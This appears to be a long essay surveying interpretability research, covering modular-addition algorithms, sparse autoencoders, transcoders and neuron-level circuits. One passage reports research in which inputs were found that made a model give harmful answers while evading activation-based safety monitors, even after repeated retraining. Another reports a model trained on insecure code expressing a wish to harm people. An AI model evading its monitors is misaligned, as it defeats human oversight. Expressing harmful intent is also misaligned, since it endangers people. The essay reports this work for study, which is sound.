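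Researchers now dispute whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard them as two versions of a more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle. At this level of abstraction, both networks do the same thing, which is to combine a few frequencies so that only one candidate is left.

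In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. In both networks, the inputs for a given frequency formed the flat disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

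The networks' outputs don't settle the matter. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varies among inputs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to its variation overall. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) scored at least 0.976, which would make them clocks. But Yip and colleagues found that pizza networks compensate for nearly opposite pairs with extra circles at twice the main frequency, which makes their logits look more like a clock's. The experiment with a single circle is harder to dismiss, because the two networks failed differently under the same treatment. Researchers can formally test whether an algorithm describes a network in such cases, but they still have to decide how detailed the algorithm should be.

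Guessing a network's algorithm from its task can also mislead in practice. Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B names the month six months after August using the same machinery it uses for ordinary addition, which works in base ten. It handles weekdays and hours the same way. The circles in this machinery have periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, although the task might suggest a circle of twelve months.

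### Building up from small parts

Olah's team proposed starting from neurons and weights and working upwards, and many researchers still do. Yip and colleagues give a good argument for this. Any part of a network that an explanation leaves as a black box might do something unexpected on an unusual input, so an explanation with black boxes is a poor basis for detecting anomalies or guaranteeing worst-case behaviour. Describing the MLP as an integral let them put limits on its errors without running it on every input, which they couldn't have done with only the description "it doubles the angle".

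But a study of a computer chip suggests that access to every small part of a system is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. The simulation covered all 3,510 transistors, and the "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

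Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's transistors in turn. About 45% of the removals made no difference to any of the three games, and about as many stopped all three. The rest affected only some of the games. These transistors carry out small general operations that any program might use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors also switched at a rate that depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they have no special role in displaying brightness. Methods applied to the whole chip did not do much better. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked up the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not the chip's organisation into registers, an arithmetic unit and logic gates.

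People often cite the microprocessor study as evidence against building up an explanation from small parts. It is equally strong evidence against summarising large-scale activity, which also failed. The better lesson is that the games were the wrong behaviours to explain. A researcher who had tested how the chip adds two numbers would have had a much better chance of finding the adder. Interpretability researchers can choose such tasks, and they can also change one signal while keeping the rest fixed, as Wang and colleagues did with the position of a repeated name. But language models may still be harder to explain than the chip, because nobody designed their internals in tidy modules.

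### Starting from representations, beliefs or characters

Other researchers would rather start at a higher level. Zou and colleagues (2023) took the rationale for their approach, *Representation Engineering*, from a distinction that Barack and Krakauer had drawn in neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, researchers explain thought by the connections between particular neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, they explain it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons, and the wiring that produces the patterns is secondary.

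Zou and colleagues give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They record the activations and find the direction along which the pairs differ most. A researcher can then measure how far a new activation lies along that direction, or push it further along and see whether the model becomes more honest. This method works on large models and doesn't require a circuit diagram. However, the direction may represent another difference between the prompts, such as being told to lie rather than lying. That is less likely if pushing activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour, but it is still possible.

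The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wants researchers to explain AI systems at a higher level still, by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Paris is in France or wanting to win a game. He uses these terms in a sense that doesn't require consciousness. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "Paris" and "France" could be active whether the model believes the statement, doubts it or merely reads it. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that would record a model's important beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. No such system exists, and it would need an account of what makes an internal state a belief with one content rather than another, which philosophers haven't agreed on even for people.

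Another proposal is to explain a model's behaviour by the character it plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many kinds of characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain the resulting AI assistant's behaviour. This account explains some otherwise puzzling results, such as Betley and colleagues' finding that a language model trained on insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. On the persona account, the training favours the sort of character who would write such code, and a malicious character is a likely candidate. When the user's prompts in the training examples explicitly request insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear. This comparison is good evidence for the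 persona account because the code is the same in both sets of training examples.

The account is less helpful when several characters would fit, and Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour supports it. They also leave open how complete the account is. The network might have goals beyond those of the Assistant, and the argument for looking inside the network is strongest here because no description of the Assistant's character would reveal such goals.

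### Combining levels

Ku and colleagues would use all three of Marr's levels, with findings at one level guiding what to look for at another. They begin with the training objective, predicting the next token. This suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if this should make no difference. In one example, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The training objective partly explains the errors, but to learn how the network counts, Ku and colleagues turn to patterns of errors, as cognitive psychologists do, and then to patching and sparse autoencoders. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar case from neuroscience, though it acknowledges that one study may not cover all three levels.

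### A workspace of concepts

A recent description of language models fits somewhere in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, the researchers computed how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

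J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the model's usual output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. Each token also has its own direction in the stream, and the researchers use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions.

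Their main experiment concerned intermediate steps that a model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

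A direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would show little about reasoning. But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer. The researchers also derived directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space later in the network, swapping the remainder changed the answer on 6% of prompts.

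They compare these results with global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared space that many processes can read. One experiment makes the comparison attractive. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Asked to name the language, it answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it offered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in Spanish. So the model has the information in at least two forms, and only some tasks depend on the one in the J-space. (Whether this has any bearing on consciousness is a separate question, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss in a commentary on the work.)

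A workspace explanation is more detailed than "the model reasons in two steps" and less detailed than a circuit. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 as the top-ranked value at successively later layers. It doesn't show how the model computes them, such as whether it adds 4 and 17 on a circle. Even at this level of detail, the explanation is incomplete. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and when the researchers tried one swap across many tasks, such as "China" for "France" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, it worked in only 76 of 192 attempts. Swaps of number words did particularly badly, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or the lens picks out the wrong directions for them. Some of the failures may be due to the lens. An improved version, which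 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, fits separate Jacobians to different groups of activations and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

### Does it matter that many arrangements can produce one behaviour?

Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if very different physical arrangements can produce it. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used this idea against the view that pain is a particular brain state, since an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. Similarly, if many internal arrangements of a network can produce the same behaviour, an explanation in terms of one of them will miss what they have in common, and it may fail when the arrangement changes.

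Networks do seem flexible in this way. In the study of the Hydra effect, other layers typically restored about 70% of a removed layer's contribution. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) attacked monitors that read a model's activations for signs of harmful output. They searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave while its activations looked normal. The model gave harmful answers over 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. When the researchers retrained a monitor on the new activations, they were able to evade it again, and they repeated this more than 70 times.

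This last result is also a problem for higher levels. The monitors included probes for harmfulness, a population-level representation of the kind Zou and colleagues study. If the network can produce harmful answers from many different patterns of activity, then explaining it in terms of patterns instead of neurons doesn't avoid multiple realisability. A description in terms of goals might, but only if someone can identify a goal without relying on any one of the patterns.

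Low-level explanation also has a simpler defence: someone who wants to know why a particular model gave a wrong answer needs to know how that model works, even if another model could have produced the same answer in another way. The pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers because it averages points, and a description general enough to cover every network that adds would leave that out. Multiple realisability does count against treating one circuit as an explanation of all networks that perform a task. How much it counts depends on how varied the arrangements are, and the clock and the pizza may turn out to be more alike than they first seemed.

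Many researchers conclude that the right level depends on the question. The frequency of "30" in ordinary text helps to explain why GPT-4 counts to 30 better than to 29, and this explanation doesn't require a circuit. The Assistant's character is currently more useful than a list of weights for predicting how training on insecure code will affect a model's behavior elsewhere. A guarantee about every input requires analyzing the inside of the MLP, as Yip and colleagues did.

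That seems right, but it doesn't make every description acceptable. If the question is which algorithm a network uses, "it adds angles" and "it averages points" are rival answers, and at most one is true of a given circle in a given network. Findings at one level can also overturn a claim at another. For example, a circle of twelve months would have been a sensible account of how Llama-3.1-8B counts forward from August, but examining the model's neurons showed that it was wrong.

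## Are learned features parts of the network or of the data?

Whatever level researchers choose to describe, they have to find the parts at that level. Since 2023 many have used sparse autoencoders, which learn the parts from the network's activations, so researchers don't have to guess them beforehand. Critics worry that an autoencoder may only pick up patterns in the text a network processes, and that the network may not use those patterns at all.

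### How an autoencoder takes an activation apart

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation *h* as a sum of items from a learned dictionary, each with its own direction, and its training penalises both the squared error and λ times the items' total activity. The encoder computes how active each item is:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* and *b* are the encoder's learned weights.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three items, with λ = 0.1. The activation is (3.2, 3.8).

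| Item | Direction | What the encoder computes | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | *h*₁ − *h*₂ = −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | *h*₂ − 2*h*₁ = −2.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2 = 5 | 5 |

Only item 3 is active, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, for a total of 0.58. Items 1 and 2 could have rebuilt the activation exactly, at strengths 3.2 and 3.8, but the penalty alone would have been 0.7. Because the objective doesn't measure how the network later uses an activation, training will favour an item for activations near (3, 4) if they are common, even if the rest of the network always reads the two neurons separately.

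Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their main dictionary had 4,096 items, including one for Arabic script and several for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Most items were much easier to interpret than the neurons. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the network kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP normally provides.

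The disputed claim is that learned features are the variables the network itself computes with. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it significant that similar features turned up in different networks. That seems weak evidence for the claim, since networks trained on similar text would also share features if the features came from the text.

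### Giraffes and elephants

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq illustrated the objection with an imaginary network that draws animals using about fifty variables, such as size and furriness. Every animal has a size and some degree of furriness, so the network uses most of the fifty for every drawing. But an autoencoder trained on the network's activations would learn the features "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active feature per animal is much sparser than using most of the fifty variables. "Giraffe" corresponds to item 3 in the table.

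The example is awkward because the giraffe item would pass so many tests. It would be active whenever the network drew a giraffe, so it would be easy to name. Turning it up would move all fifty variables towards their giraffe values, and the network would draw a giraffe. Yet no step in the network takes "giraffe" as an input, and working out how the network would draw a small furry giraffe would require the fifty variables.

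The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that a language model is not much like this network. A language model does many tasks that rarely overlap, so most of what it can compute is irrelevant at any given moment. Variables that track the metre of a poem, for example, are of little use when the model is completing a line of Python. On this view, the sparsity is a fact about how the network works, and researchers are right to look for it with an autoencoder.

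This is a good reason to expect sparsity across tasks, but a network may still use all the variables for a given task at once. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses all five of its frequencies on every input, much as the drawing network uses size for every animal. A language model could likewise use different variables for different tasks, but use all of a task's variables on every input within it. An autoencoder would then correctly separate poetry from Python, but within each it would still learn features like "giraffe", which stand for common combinations of variables rather than the variables themselves.

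Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, proposed a test in which autoencoders are trained on networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so if its dictionary is as easy to interpret as a trained network's, the interpretability must come from something other than learning, most obviously the data.

### Networks with random weights

Bricken and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, which kept the same numbers but destroyed what the network had learned. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled network. Many of the dictionary's items responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others, which the researchers couldn't make sense of, responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. They concluded that training adds structure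 that isn't in the distribution of tokens alone.

The researchers also pointed out that the autoencoder gets no information about how later parts of the network use an activation, so if an item's downstream effects make sense, the network must be responsible. The effects did make sense. The Arabic item raised the probability of Arabic tokens, and when the researchers held an item at a high value, the network wrote text that matched their interpretation of it. This shows that the directions affect the network's output, but not that the network uses each one as a unit, because turning up "giraffe" would also have produced matching text.

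Larger models made the test look worse for autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping each matrix's mean and variance;
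- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, so that not even the identity of the token survived.

They then sampled 100 items from each autoencoder. A language model explained each item based on examples of text that activated it. Given the explanation and new examples with some tokens marked, it then judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the item. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings. The gap in explanation scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier one-layer result.

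This is probably because the random networks' items are simple. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each item's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The random networks had items for words such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", whose activity is easy to predict. Only the trained networks had items that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations.

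A random network could have interpretable features because it preserves sparse structure already in its input. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where few entries of *z* are nonzero. Multiplying by any matrix *W*, including a random one, gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a sum of new directions with the same sparse *z*. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random layers with a nonlinearity may even add sparse structure, but they did not settle whether preserving or adding it is more important in transformers.

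They undermined the practice of citing a high average explanation score as evidence that a dictionary has captured something learned. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing special in trained networks, and their measurements suggest that autoencoders do find something special there. Marks's test also has a limit that better scores wouldn't remove. Even if an autoencoder found giraffes in a trained drawing network and only uninteresting patterns in a random one, the giraffes would still not be the trained network's variables.

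Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while fixing the encoder or the dictionary at random values, or letting each dictionary direction move a limited distance from its random start. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. The limited-movement version came closest to normal autoencoders on reconstruction and interpretability, but its directions could still change substantially. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6. That is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about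 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for nostalgebraist's side, because the features in it really are sparse. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found the common directions and missed most of the rare ones, yet still accounted for about 71% of the variance.

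### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If the learned features were the network's own variables, the size of the dictionary shouldn't matter much once it was large enough. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. As their dictionaries grew, a single feature for base64 text split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

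In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries behave like this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

To test completeness, they added individual items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some items improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, so adding the item counted it twice. Of the 1,536 items in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder was especially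 inaccurate wherever that item was active.

Researchers tested whether the learned directions could be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on all 49,152 of them. The second autoencoder had a dictionary of 2,304 items and used about four to represent each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into items including science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a direction's parts, it picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

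Leask and colleagues attribute the composite items to the sparsity penalty, using an example close to Bushnaq's. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs only six items to describe them, and two are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine items, one for each combination. This adds no information but lowers the penalty, because only one item is active for each shape. Some items in their larger dictionaries did resemble several items in a smaller one, as this account predicts.

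The Einstein result is weaker than the example suggests, because the meta autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the rest. The meta autoencoder was also a sparse autoencoder, so the parts it found are open to the same objection as the original items. "Famous person" may be no more a variable of the network than "Einstein" is. The experiments are still evidence against the hope that larger dictionaries of this kind will converge on one ideal list. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

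### Explaining a substitute

The most ambitious use of learned features so far is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces sparse autoencoders with transcoders. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, but a transcoder approximates an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for a step of computation. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

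The researchers then replaced all of a model's MLP blocks with the transcoder and explained the resulting "replacement model" rather than the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its top choice for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time, counting only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the average reconstruction error was 21.7% with 30 million features.

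Because errors build up from layer to layer, the researchers make another substitute model for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at each point and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's exactly. The researchers then trace which features affect which others, drop the less important ones, and draw the rest as a graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote the correct initial.

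Matching outputs can't establish that a graph of the substitute explains the original network, since different algorithms, such as the "clock" and the "pizza", can both add correctly. Matching the activations at every layer is a stricter requirement. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares it to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same program. But the note also gives a small example in which the original network computes absolute values, part of the data is repeated, and a transcoder still ends up with a different mechanism.

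Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge from the network's computation, because a feature can write directly to a layer far above it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that in a toy network that computes logical functions, the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in a language model given an analogy about capitals. A transcoder limited to one layer at a time showed a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version reduced to a few features near the start. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about how the model works if the model really does go back and forth between the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features.

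The better evidence comes from interventions on the original model. When the researchers removed one item's direction from it and measured the change in another item's activity, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. When they made the same change in the original and the substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed several related items at once and picked the layer where the effect was strongest. Both choices make a graph easier to confirm. An explanation of the substitute seems trustworthy as far as interventions like these agree with it, which at present means over a few layers and for fairly broad groups of items.

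Some failures are simpler. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the circuit-tracing graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out how the model finds the name, because circuit tracing holds the attention patterns fixed. Elhage and colleagues could already explain such predictions by induction heads in 2021.

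Arithmetic may be an example of learned features reflecting patterns in the data rather than the variables the network uses. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the transcoder has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, along with others for approximate size. Researchers studying how other models represent numbers found circles with periods such as 10 and 100, which could cover every pair of final digits with a few variables. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some may be by-products of such circles. But they also found important features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, that circles don't describe well. The features and the circles may each describe part of the computation.

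### What counts as a feature?

Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "feature". Ameisen and colleagues use it for the items of a trained dictionary, while Leask and colleagues call those items "latents" and keep "feature" for what the items are supposed to capture.

| A feature is | What would have to be true | Is "giraffe" one in the drawing network? |
|---|---|---|
| An item in a trained dictionary (Ameisen and colleagues) | Only that training produced it | Yes |
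| Something that predicts a concept and affects related behaviour (Barez and colleagues) | Its activity tracks the concept, and changing it changes the behaviour | Yes |
| A property of the input that the network computes (Leask and colleagues) | The network works the property out | Only if some layer identifies the animal |
| One of a basic set of directions that make up the others (Bricken and colleagues) | Such a set exists | No, because size, furriness and the rest make it up |
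| A variable the network computes with (the standard in Bushnaq's objection) | Later steps use it separately from other variables | No |

Most published evidence is about the first two definitions. Explanation scores show that people or language models can name an item, and steering shows that its direction has an effect. Neither gives much evidence about the last definition, which a mechanistic explanation needs in order to predict what happens in a new combination of circumstances. To test it, a researcher would have to change one proposed variable while holding the others fixed, and check that later layers respond as that variable's role requires. In the drawing network, that would mean making a giraffe furrier without making it less tall. It would also help to know which directions the later weights act on, but ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained without that information. This is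 one reason some researchers look for the parts in the neurons or weights themselves.

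## Can neurons or weights serve as the parts?

Neurons and weights have a clear advantage over a learned dictionary because they are part of the network and don't have to approximate it. The nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron's input separately, so a neuron is literally a variable the network computes with. It always corresponds to a step of the computation, which the "giraffe" item might not. However, a single neuron may take part in so many unrelated computations that nobody can say what it contributes.

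### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Olah and colleagues' neuron for cat faces and car fronts suggested that this worry was justified, and *Toy Models of Superposition* offered a reason for it. Researchers at Anthropic and Harvard trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values *x* through a narrow hidden layer and recover it on the other side:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction that stands for one feature in the hidden layer. With two hidden dimensions and five features, the directions can form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Measuring the hidden vector along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, ReLU removes the negative values, and only feature 1 is left, at 0.69. (Slightly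 longer directions, with the bias scaled to match, bring it back to 1.)

Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Feature 2 lies between them and comes out at 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, while features 1 and 3 each get 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which is below zero. The output therefore contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar case, in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple". So the arrangement works only if features are rarely active at the same time.

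Features in the trained networks did form pentagons and other regular shapes, and whether a feature was in superposition changed abruptly. The researchers also showed that networks can do some kinds of computation in superposition, but thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The hidden layer in the equation above has no nonlinearity of its own, so it is more like a transformer's residual stream than its MLP neurons.

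Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer's features are perpendicular but don't line up with its neurons. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features.

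Audits in 2023 made neurons look unsuitable as the parts. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion.

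### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons came from measuring in the wrong place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as the nodes of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. (The researchers are at Transluce, a non-profit lab, and Stanford.) The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where "does" is right and "do" is wrong. They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 others for testing it. The sentences in a pair, *x* and *x*′, differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. Each neuron *v* got a score

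(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where *m* is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The score estimates how much the neuron's change between the two sentences contributes to the choice of verb. The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the rest with their averages and checked whether the preference for the right verb survived. They also did the reverse, removing the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

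A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of autoencoder features had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because they measured neurons at the MLP block's output, where the second matrix has already mixed them. Measuring the activations before that matrix made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing a noisy estimate of the derivative with a better one.

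This result bears on the choice of parts because the tests change the original model rather than a substitute for it. If the network computed with the autoencoder's features and neurons were arbitrary mixtures of them, a neuron circuit should have been much larger. But agreement in four templates is about as simple as grammar gets, and the neurons in a small circuit can still do other things elsewhere. A second experiment gives better evidence about roles. On questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the researchers found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as the one from city to state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons.

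### Does a typical neuron have one job?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, thinks researchers can understand most neurons one at a time. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain mysterious. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models a neuron multiplies two quantities,

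activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where *g* and *u* are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can either add its output direction to the residual stream or subtract it, and it may do these in quite different texts. Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it makes a high figure easier to reach. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could do one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative.

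Cammarata attributes much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it already detects to related things as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. But the grouping records how one use led to the next, whereas it would carry no information if unrelated things shared the neuron merely because they don't interfere, as in superposition.

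Cammarata also retracts a well-known example. In 2019 he and Olah found the car feature that *Zoom In* describes, spread over neurons for dogs, and they believed the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now writes that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network wasn't storing the feature there for later use. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. This removes the original example of superposition, but it was one circuit in one image classifier, and its retraction doesn't show that superposition is absent from language models.

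Cammarata's experiments with the image classifier InceptionV1 are better evidence. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and the training data but changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, and he reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret, by his own judgement. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, whereas superposition suggests that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated things together. The case for neurons may still have to be made separately for each network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable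 explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's architecture is to blame too.

A second Goodfire team, which included Cammarata, quantified the claim in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

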